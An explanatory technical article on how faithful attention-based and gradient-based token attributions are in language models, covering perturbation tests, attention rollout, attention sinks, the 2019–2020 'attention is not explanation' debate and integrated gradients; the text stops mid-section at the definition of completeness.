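# How faithful attention and gradient attributions are, by task and by perturbation method

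## What attribution scores are and how their faithfulness is tested

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. Given one input and one output, a method assigns each part of the input a numerical score for its importance to that output. For text, the parts are tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads.

A language model turns tokens into probabilities by converting each token into a list of numbers and passing the lists through many layers of arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the settings of that arithmetic over a large set of examples until the outputs fit. A model that sorts film reviews might take in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and return a probability of 0.78 that the review is positive. A chatbot works the same way, but its probabilities are for the next token of its reply.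 People can't tell from either kind of probability why the model produced it.

Attention and gradients can both be used to look for the tokens a model based its output on. Many language models use attention to mix information between tokens. The model computes a weight for each token, and these weights can also serve as importance scores. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the numbers representing a token change very slightly, so the output is sensitive to tokens with large gradients.

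The two can give very different answers. On the review above, in an example from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive" while the gradient picks out "a" and "movie". Variants of the same technique can also disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) ran four common methods on one film-review sentence and one model. The token "eastwood" ranked as most important under a plain gradient method, least important under two other methods, and in the middle under the fourth. A developer who suspected that actors' names were swaying the model would not know what to conclude. Such disagreement is not limited to this example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods over four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was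 below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, explain why such disputes should not be settled by choosing the highlights that make sense. They separate faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

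An explanation that helps users isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though no highlight reflected how the model reached its output.

The distinction matters most when a model has learned a shortcut, or spurious cue, which is a feature that goes with the right label in the training data but isn't what the developers wanted the model to learn. Bastings and colleagues cite findings that film-review models largely ignore the rest of a review once it contains a phrase such as "3 out of 10". For such a model, a faithful attribution ranks "3 out of 10" at the top and the reviewer's complaints about the plot near the bottom. It would also give a high rank to a cue such as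 an actor's name or a stray formatting mark, and developers most need to see the highlights that look odd.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give a starker case in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They trained a model on reading-comprehension exercises, each with a passage, a question and several candidate answers, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they blanked out the questions, the model kept its original answer on 64.0% of the exercises, and in most of those cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person asked to mark the important words would surely mark some of the question, but for many of these exercises those marks would poorly describe how the model chose its answer.

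Larger and newer models still rely on spurious correlations. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that current language models rely on correlations between sentence structure and subject matter. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which stronger spurious correlations, such as those between names and nationalities, led models to give false answers confidently. A faithful attribution therefore shows the reasons behind a model's answer even when those reasons are bad.

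Some direct evidence also suggests that plausibility is a poor proxy for faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty tested three models on about 400 examples each, and measured whether the overlap between attributions and human-marked words correlated with a test-based faithfulness score. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. A correlation much below 0.14 could easily go undetected in samples of that size, so a weak link remains possible. A strong link looks unlikely, at least on the single task they studied.

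### Perturbing the input

If human judgement cannot settle the matter, the model's own behaviour is the obvious place to turn. The usual test has four steps:

1. Rank the tokens by their attribution scores.
2. Perturb some of them, which means removing them or replacing them with something else.
3. Run the model again on the altered text.
4. Compare the new output with a reference, usually the original output.

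Leave-one-out, the simplest procedure of this kind, is itself an attribution method. It removes each token or sentence in turn, leaving the others in place, and records the change in output. Most tests of other attribution methods perturb a group of tokens at once. The group of top-scoring tokens, for example the top 20%, is called the rationale.

The standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Write *x* for the full text, *r* for the rationale, and *p* for the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted on the full text. That class stays fixed throughout, even if the altered text would lead the model to predict another. Then:

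comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the prediction's probability when only the rationale is removed. A large fall is good for the attribution because it shows that the prediction depended on those tokens. Sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is kept. A small fall is good in this case, since it shows that the rationale was enough to support the prediction by itself. The name is confusing because a *low* sufficiency score indicates a *more* sufficient rationale. Either score can be negative, when the alteration makes the model more confident.

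In an invented example, a model was trained on many glowing reviews of a director named Marlowe and learned to treat the name as a sign of praise. Given the sentence "Marlowe's new film is slow in places but often tender", it assigns a probability of 0.90 to the positive label. The sentence has ten tokens if each word counts as one, so a rationale of the top 20% has two. One attribution method selects "Marlowe's" and "tender", while another selects "often" and "tender", which most readers would find the better explanation.

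| Rationale | *p* without rationale | Comprehensiveness | *p* of rationale alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlowe's, tender | 0.35 | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06 |
| often, tender | 0.78 | 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |

The rationale with the director's name scores better than the more plausible pair on both measures. Deleting it removes most of the model's confidence, and the two words "Marlowe's tender" are nearly enough on their own to restore the original prediction.

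In real cases, clues often overlap. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, use the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Either sentence alone shows that the review is positive. The rationale "great" can therefore score very well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness, because "liked" still supports the prediction after "great" is removed.

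In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed a small model with four input features in which leave-one-out, comprehensiveness and sufficiency each lead to a different choice of features. With the output scaled to a probability of 1 for the full input, removing features 1 to 4 individually lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so leave-one-out would select features 1 and 2. Of the three pairs they compare, that pair has the worst score on both other measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.70 and a sufficiency of 0.95. Features 2 and 3 have the best sufficiency, at 0.65, and features 3 and 4 the best comprehensiveness, at 0.95. The results differ because the features interact, not because of a measurement error. The effect of removing two features together is not the sum of the effects of removing each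 alone. Jacovi and Goldberg had already noted that scores of this kind rest on what they call the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude from the conflict that a rationale has no definite meaning until someone specifies one. It could mean "the prediction depends on these words" or "these words are enough for the prediction", which are different statements about the model. This seems right. Someone looking for a spurious cue probably cares about dependence first, while someone who wants a short extract that justifies an answer cares more about sufficiency.

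Whether gradients appear more faithful than attention also depends on the choice of measure. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, attention agreed better than the gradient with the human-marked passages on six of the seven datasets, and the gradient had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. Together, these results fit the common view that attention is plausible without being faithful. But attention had the better sufficiency score on five of the seven, mostly by small margins.

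### Why there is no answer key

Faithfulness has to be tested indirectly because nobody has a list of which tokens a real model used, so attributions cannot be checked directly. The output comes from a very large number of numerical operations in which every token can affect how every other is handled, and Madsen and colleagues note that the models are too complex for anyone to know the correct explanation. Human annotators cannot supply the list either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation, they would not need one. Human-marked rationales record which words a person would rely on. Sarpong and Commey point out that an attribution could match these rationales perfectly and still be unfaithful if the model relied on something outside the marked words.

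Researchers can plant a cue in the data so that they know some of the tokens an attribution method should rank highly. Bastings and colleagues added made-up tokens to part of the training data, where those tokens determined the label. They confirmed that the model had learned to use the tokens, then checked whether each attribution method ranked them at the top. Madsen and colleagues consider this the most valid of the earlier approaches but caution that a model may behave quite differently on examples without a planted cue.

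Perturbation tests are thus a proxy for faithfulness. Ju and colleagues argue that deleting a single token and measuring the change is the same as leave-one-out. Scoring another method by this test measures how closely that method resembles leave-one-out, and nobody has shown that leave-one-out attributions are correct. They conclude that researchers should not use such tests to rank attribution methods.

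That objection goes a little too far. How a model responds to a specified deletion is a fact about the model, so an attribution that predicts such responses has captured something real. Basu and Chakraborty call this behavioural faithfulness, in contrast to mechanistic faithfulness, which would require examining the model's internal representations. The objection does rule out treating the result of one test as a method's overall faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg reach a compatible position for a different reason. They argue that every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails, and they recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

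### Three choices in every test

A perturbation test requires choosing which tokens to perturb, what to replace them with, and what to compare the result with. Published scores are hard to interpret unless the reader knows all three choices.

Perturbing the rationale tests comprehensiveness, and perturbing the rest of the tokens tests sufficiency. Both tests also require choosing how many tokens the rationale contains. DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the human-marked rationales in each dataset, and separately averaged results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses five sizes from 10% to 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty use the top 20%. A method that finds the most important word but ranks the others badly will look better when the rationale is small.

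The tester can delete the tokens and close the gap, overwrite them with a neutral marker, or replace them with other words. This rule, called the perturbation operator, can change which attribution method scores best, as Ju and colleagues showed by comparing three methods on short film reviews. Under deletion, leave-one-out, which itself works by deletion, scored best, with an average drop in probability of 0.541 against 0.477 for the runner-up. When they replaced words with likely substitutes, a method that also works by substitution scored best, 0.391 to 0.378. A third method, last in both comparisons, scored best when they used a padding rule close to its own. Part of the problem is that altered text can be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may reflect the unusual input as much as the loss of the tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026)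 therefore makes validity a separate condition of faithfulness, which for a test that masks tokens means that the model must have been trained on masked text.

Both formulas above compare the result with the model's original prediction, but this comparison does not show whether a given drop is large. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest attainable scores on this type of test depend on the model, so a raw score of 0.3 can mean different things for different models. Comparing the result with the score for randomly ordered tokens is more informative. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, DeYoung and colleagues measured a sufficiency of 0.583 for attention, 0.472 for the gradient and 0.487 for tokens in random order. Lower is better, so attention did worse than random order and the gradient did only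 slightly better.

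## How attention weights become importance scores

A model computes attention weights every time it produces an output, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. This has made them a popular way to explain predictions. But a single prediction involves far more weights than tokens, so anyone using them this way has to choose how to reduce them to one score per token.

Most current language models are transformers, which update each token's list of numbers, called its vector, layer by layer. Attention is the step in which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. The model first computes three new vectors from each token's current one: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. When token *i* takes in information from the tokens *j*, the calculation is:

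*s*ᵢⱼ = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*

αᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ᵢₘ)

*output*ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

The first line measures how well the query of token *i* matches the key of token *j*, where *d* is the number of entries in each key. The second line, known as softmax, turns the match scores into the attention weights αᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1. For example, match scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The third line adds the value vectors together in those proportions.

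Each layer contains several heads, which perform this calculation in parallel with different settings. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*). BERT, an older model that many studies of attention use, has no such mask.

### From many weights to one score per token

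The basic version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads. On a text of 122 tokens, each of the 144 heads produces a 122 by 122 grid of weights, about 2.1 million in all. An attribution has only one score per token, so these weights have to be reduced to 122 scores.

Choosing a row of the grid is fairly easy. Classifiers like BERT usually make their prediction from the final vector of a special marker at the start of the text, so the relevant row contains the marker's attention weights on the other tokens. In a model that generates text, the relevant row is the last token's, because the model uses that token's vector to compute the probabilities for the next token.

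Combining weights across layers and heads is harder. One common choice is to use only the last layer, as *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) does for transformers. Another is to average over all layers. Within a layer, the developer can take either the mean or the maximum over heads, and the choice can change how tokens rank. Suppose one head gives three tokens weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40. The means are 0.375, 0.40 and 0.225, so the second token ranks highest. The maximums are 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, so the first token ranks highest. The attention formula doesn't determine which ranking is right, because the weights don't measure how much each head affects the output. Some later methods learn from data how much each head should count.

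### Attention rollout

Weights from the last layer alone are also hard to attribute to individual words. By that layer, the vector at the position of "film" contains information from other words too, so a large weight on that position may reflect any of them. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original tokens.

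Rollout starts by averaging the heads in each layer into one matrix, *W*. It then allows for the residual connection, a path that carries each token's old vector forward and adds the attention output to it. Abnar and Zuidema represent this path with the identity matrix *I*, in which every token gives a weight of 1 to itself, and they count the two paths equally. The adjusted matrices are then multiplied together, from the last layer *L* down to the first:

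*A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*

*rollout* = *A*_L × … × *A*₂ × *A*₁

In an invented example, a two-layer classifier reads a marker followed by "dull film" and makes its prediction from the marker's final vector. Each cell lists the weights for the marker, "dull", and "film", in that order.

| Position doing the attending | Raw weights (*W*) | Adjusted weights (*A*) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, marker | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
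| Layer 1, marker | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "dull" | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "film" | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |

The rollout score for "dull" sums the contributions of every route from the marker in layer 2 back to that word: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.35. The score for "film" is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, and the marker gets the remaining 0.40. The last layer's raw weights rank "film" well above "dull", but rollout reverses the order because the "film" position already contained a good deal of information from "dull".

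Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They compared raw attention weights and rollout scores with leave-one-out scores, computed by replacing each word with a placeholder. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. The correlation for raw weights was 0.69 in the first layer but fell to around zero in the middle layers, as one would expect if mixing were the problem.

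The improvement was much smaller on a sentiment model. Over 100 examples, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout may work best on tasks like verb agreement, where one word determines the answer.

Rollout also simplifies the model. It gives the residual path half the weight in every layer, regardless of the vectors' sizes, and leaves out the value vectors and the other calculations between attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" to mean only what the rollout matrix encodes, not how the model's vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that the scores do not depend on which class the model favours. So rollout would give the same explanation for "positive" as for "negative".

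In text generators that use a causal mask, early tokens are visible to more positions than late ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the start of the text unless the user corrects for it. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and measured a mean average precision of 23.1 on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method.

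### Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

Even within one head, a token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its weight. The third line of the formula multiplies the two, and the value vector can be close to zero. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09, and the second contributes one of length 0.5, which is more than five times as long.

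Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gave very large weights to the marker that separates two passages, but the marker's value vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69). The marker therefore contributed little despite its large weights. This helps explain an earlier finding that changing the marker's weights hardly affected BERT's predictions.

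Kobayashi and colleagues propose scoring tokens by the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. This change matters most for markers and punctuation. For other tokens, the correlation between the weight and the vector's length before weighting was only −0.06, and those lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average. Length also ignores direction, so two tokens could both score highly even if their vectors largely cancelled.

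In models that generate text, the first token often absorbs much of the attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines attention sinks as tokens that receive extremely high weights but carry little information. A common explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head must place its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first position is convenient because every later token can attend to it, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes.

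*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes one head of Gemma 7B, a Google model, that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker that begins the text. The marker has the smallest value vector, so attending to it effectively switches the head off and leaves the other vectors almost unchanged.

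Such heads are common in large models. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave the opening marker an average weight of at least 0.8, compared with 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement on another model in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention, averaged over layers, and 83% in one layer.

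These tokens can still affect the model's predictions. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink carries information about the whole input. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the marker always first, and removing it raised the model's prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. A test that deleted the marker would find a large effect and appear to confirm its high attention score. But the marker is the same in every text, so it can't by itself explain why the model called one review positive and another negative.

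Leaving markers out of the ranking is an obvious fix, but it works less well if the model was trained without a fixed marker. Barbero and colleagues found that the sink then forms on the first token, which could be an ordinary word with a real effect on the prediction. Sun and colleagues found that sinks can be suppressed without making a model worse at predicting text, so two equally good models could have very different attention patterns.

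Attention weights also have no sign. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model classifies a restaurant review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage" as negative. Attention can only give both phrases positive scores, even though "horrible garbage" supports the prediction and "good service" counts against it.

### The debate of 2019 and 2020

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) brought these problems to prominence. Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word and carries information forward. Their networks read in both directions and had a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

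Kendall's τ measures how similarly two methods rank words by importance, and is about 0 for unrelated rankings. On IMDB film reviews, τ averaged about 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, τ between attention and gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before attention combined them, τ between attention and gradients was about 0.65 on both tasks.

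To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace changed only the trained network's attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random, 100 times for each text, and often saw little change in the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the output by no more than 0.01 on classification tasks. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was effectively the same. Changing the weights did change the predictions for medical notes that the model had classified as showing diabetes. They suggest that a few words in such notes are very strong evidence.

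Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested how well attention weights rank importance. They set the weights to zero one after another, starting with the largest, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and counted how many they had to remove before the model's decision changed. A better ranking should require fewer removals. They compared attention with a random order and with a ranking by gradient, which here measured how strongly the decision responded to each attention weight.

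Removing items in order of attention weight often changed the model's decision after fewer removals than a random order, but after more than a gradient-based order. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Removing only the item with the highest attention weight usually left the decision unchanged, although Serrano and Smith note that some texts repeat the same evidence in several places.

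Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the correlation results but objecting to the altered weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights chosen separately for each text do not come from any trained model. They also argued that finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

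Wiegreffe and Pinter first replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights and trained the network again. On a news classification task, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that such tasks are of little use for studying attention because the model doesn't need it. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting points, to see how much attention varies without deliberate interference. It varied a good deal on diabetes notes classified as negative, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found less surprising.

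The third test used attention weights from one network to guide a simpler one that saw each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help the simpler network.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes (F1) | Anaemia (F1) | Short film reviews (F1) | IMDB reviews (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
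| Weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights beat both equal weights and the simple network's own weights on all four tasks, so they must contain some general information about which words matter. The adversarial weights in the last row came from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked to a degree. On IMDB, an adversary matched the original's accuracy with weights that differed by 0.405 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. But pushing the weights further apart generally changed the predictions more than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested, and strongly adversarial weights were poor guides on every task except anaemia.

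Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned continued efforts to make attention work as an explanation. People who use it this way usually want to know which input words mattered most, and the likely user is a developer who cares about faithfulness. Saliency methods, which include gradients and leave-one-out, were designed for that purpose. They usually take into account the whole calculation from input to output, whereas attention weights reflect one intermediate point, where each word's representation may already contain information from other words. A basic gradient also takes little compute, since it needs only one extra backward pass through the model.

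### Which arguments survive

The weak correlation between attention and gradients means that at least one of them may be unfaithful, but it doesn't by itself show which. Jain and Wallace caution against treating gradients as the ground truth. They also computed the gradients with the attention weights held fixed, which leaves out any effect a word has by changing where the model attends.

Kendall's τ is also a problem because it counts every pair of tokens equally. The average IMDB review in their data has 179 tokens. Suppose two methods agree perfectly on the top five and rank the other 174 in unrelated orders. Only 880 of the 15,931 pairs involve a top-five token, so the expected τ is about 0.06, even though both methods would show a developer the same top five tokens.

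Jain and Wallace recognised that unimportant words could add noise, but noted that gradients and leave-one-out agree with each other considerably better than either agrees with attention. This suggests that noise doesn't fully explain attention's weaker agreement with them. However, gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the output responds to a change in a word, so we should expect some agreement between them whether or not they are faithful.

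A better argument is that attention agreed much more closely with gradients when the network processed each word separately. Serrano and Smith found a similar pattern with a test that directly changed the model's decisions. Both results suggest that mixing information across words is a major reason attention weights can be poor importance scores. Transformers mix information across tokens in every layer, so they probably have the same problem, though these experiments did not include them.

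The experiments with alternative weights support a narrower conclusion than the title *Attention is not Explanation* suggests. Finding other weights that produce the same answer doesn't make the original weights a false record of how the model computed it. But the experiments do undermine the claim that a model gave its answer *because* it attended to particular words, if this means that attending elsewhere would have changed the answer.

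Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights remains a useful check on whether a task needs attention. It can't show that a particular model doesn't use its attention weights, because the network with equal weights was trained separately and may have learned another way to do the task. The results from the guided network show that attention carries useful information, but not that it identifies what the original model used for a given prediction.

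Bastings and Filippova are right that a method should suit the question, and their argument implies that people who use attention as an explanation should have to show that it is faithful. They also cite work in which researchers trained models to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them, so attention can be misleading. But using a method that follows the whole calculation, as the gradient does, doesn't guarantee a faithful result. In DeYoung and colleagues' e-SNLI results, ranking words by gradient barely beat ranking them randomly on sufficiency, and Bastings and Filippova do not endorse any particular saliency method.

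### Checking the direction of the effect

Liu and colleagues turned the missing sign into a test. Their faithfulness violation test takes the token with the largest score, ignoring whether that score is positive or negative, and perturbs it. If *w* is the token's score and Δ*C* is the fall in the model's confidence in its original prediction, a violation occurs when:

*w* × Δ*C* < 0

A positive score should mean that the token supported the prediction, so removing the token should lower the model's confidence. Attention scores are always positive, so they fail this test whenever removing the highest-scoring token makes the model more confident.

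The test covered nine datasets, with results averaged over three perturbation operators: deleting the token, replacing it with a mask, and zeroing the attention it receives. The simpler models in the table have a single attention mechanism, like the models in the earlier debate. Integrated gradients averages gradients over many inputs between a blank input and the real one.

| Method | Violations, simpler models | Violations, transformers | Comprehensiveness, transformers |
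|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% | 0.028 |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% | 0.136 |
| Attention × value length | 24.4% | 42.3% | 0.146 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 43.4% | 0.073 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% | 0.120 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 6.9% | 28.7% | 0.127 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | not applicable | 21.2% | 0.318 |

In transformers, raw attention was barely better than random scores at choosing a token that supported the prediction. But its comprehensiveness was much higher than random, so groups of highly weighted tokens did tend to matter. Integrated gradients clearly outperformed attention in the simpler models but had almost no advantage in transformers. Multiplying attention by its gradient across all layers gave the best result on both transformer measures.

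Liu and colleagues attribute much of attention's failure to its inability to show direction, but a further experiment on the simpler models showed that its choice of top token was at least as much of a problem. Multiplying each attention weight by only the sign of its gradient keeps the same token at the top but can correct its direction. On Yelp reviews, this reduced violations from 31% to 16%. Multiplying by only the size of the gradient leaves every score positive but can put a different token at the top, and it reduced violations to 15%. Using both reduced them to 2%. On news articles, the sign alone reduced violations from 28% to 18%, and the size alone reduced them to 7%.

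The test examines only one token per input and counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one. A violation doesn't mean that the token was irrelevant, because a token that counts against the prediction still influenced the model. Both transformers answered questions about pictures and had image regions among their inputs, so their near-random results may not apply to text-only models.

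## How gradients become importance scores

Unlike an attention weight, a gradient reflects the whole calculation between a token and the output. But the gradient for one token is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so developers must again choose how to reduce it to a single score. The main options measure different things and can rank the same tokens differently.

A language model starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding. Write *e* for one token's embedding and *S* for the output score that needs explaining. In a classifier, *S* might be the probability of the predicted class or its logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. In a text generator, it is usually the logit or log-probability of the next token. The gradient is then:

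∇*S* = (∂*S*/∂*e*₁, ∂*S*/∂*e*₂, …, ∂*S*/∂*e*ₙ)

Each entry in the gradient is the rate at which *S* changes when one number in the embedding changes very slightly and everything else stays the same. A backward pass computes these rates by starting at the output and applying the chain rule layer by layer back to the embeddings. One backward pass gives the gradients for every token in the text.

### Gradient norm and input × gradient

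The two simplest scores come from the same approximation. If a token's embedding moves by a small amount δ, then:

*S*(*e* + δ) ≈ *S*(*e*) + ∇*S* · δ

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose δ has a small fixed length ε but can point in any direction. The output changes most when δ points along the gradient, and the change is then ε times the gradient's length:

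‖∇*S*‖ = √((∂*S*/∂*e*₁)² + … + (∂*S*/∂*e*ₙ)²)

The gradient norm is the length of a token's gradient, and it measures how far a tiny change to the token could move the output. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain next-word predictions. In one example with Meta's Llama 3.2, the gradient norms link the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

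Like an attention weight, the gradient norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. The norm reflects the small change to a token's embedding that would affect the output most, and that change may have little to do with what the token contributes. This is one possible reason why function words such as "a" sometimes get high gradient scores.

Input × gradient uses a particular change instead of the most influential one. Setting δ to −*e* moves the embedding to zero, and the approximation becomes:

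*S*(*e*) − *S*(0) ≈ *e* · ∇*S*

The right-hand side estimates how far the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero and the gradient stayed the same all the way. This estimate can be positive or negative. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, uses this score partly because it takes little compute.

Two tokens with invented two-number embeddings show how the rankings can differ:

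| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tense | (2, −1) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 |
| gripping | (0.5, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30 |

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between gradients and input × gradient with two investments. Capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so any extra dollar should go into the second. But input × gradient gives $105,000 for the first investment and $10,000 for the second, which is how much each contributes to the final $115,000. Ancona and colleagues argue that an explanation should usually break down the output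 this way.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Both scores can miss a feature that clearly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so input × gradient is 2 × 0 = 0, even though changing *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This problem is called saturation.

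A review full of praise can have a similar effect, because once the model is confident, a small change to any one word barely changes its output. In a typical two-class model, the final step multiplies every token's gradient by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the probability *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. This shrinks all the scores equally, so their ranking stays the same. Saturation deeper inside the model is more harmful because it can shrink one token's gradient and not another's.

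Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along a path instead of measuring it at one point. The path is a straight line from a baseline *x*′, which represents an absence of information, to the real input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here *F* is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For text, *x*ᵢ is one number in a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of the attributions for all the numbers in its embedding. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the attribution is (2 − 0) × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

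In practice, integrated gradients averages the gradient over a limited number of points. Four points at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 have gradients of 1, 1, 0 and 0, whose average gives the right answer here. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that input × gradient is the same as integrated gradients with a single step. That step uses a baseline of zero and takes the gradient only at the real input.

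Integrated gradients also has a property called completeness:

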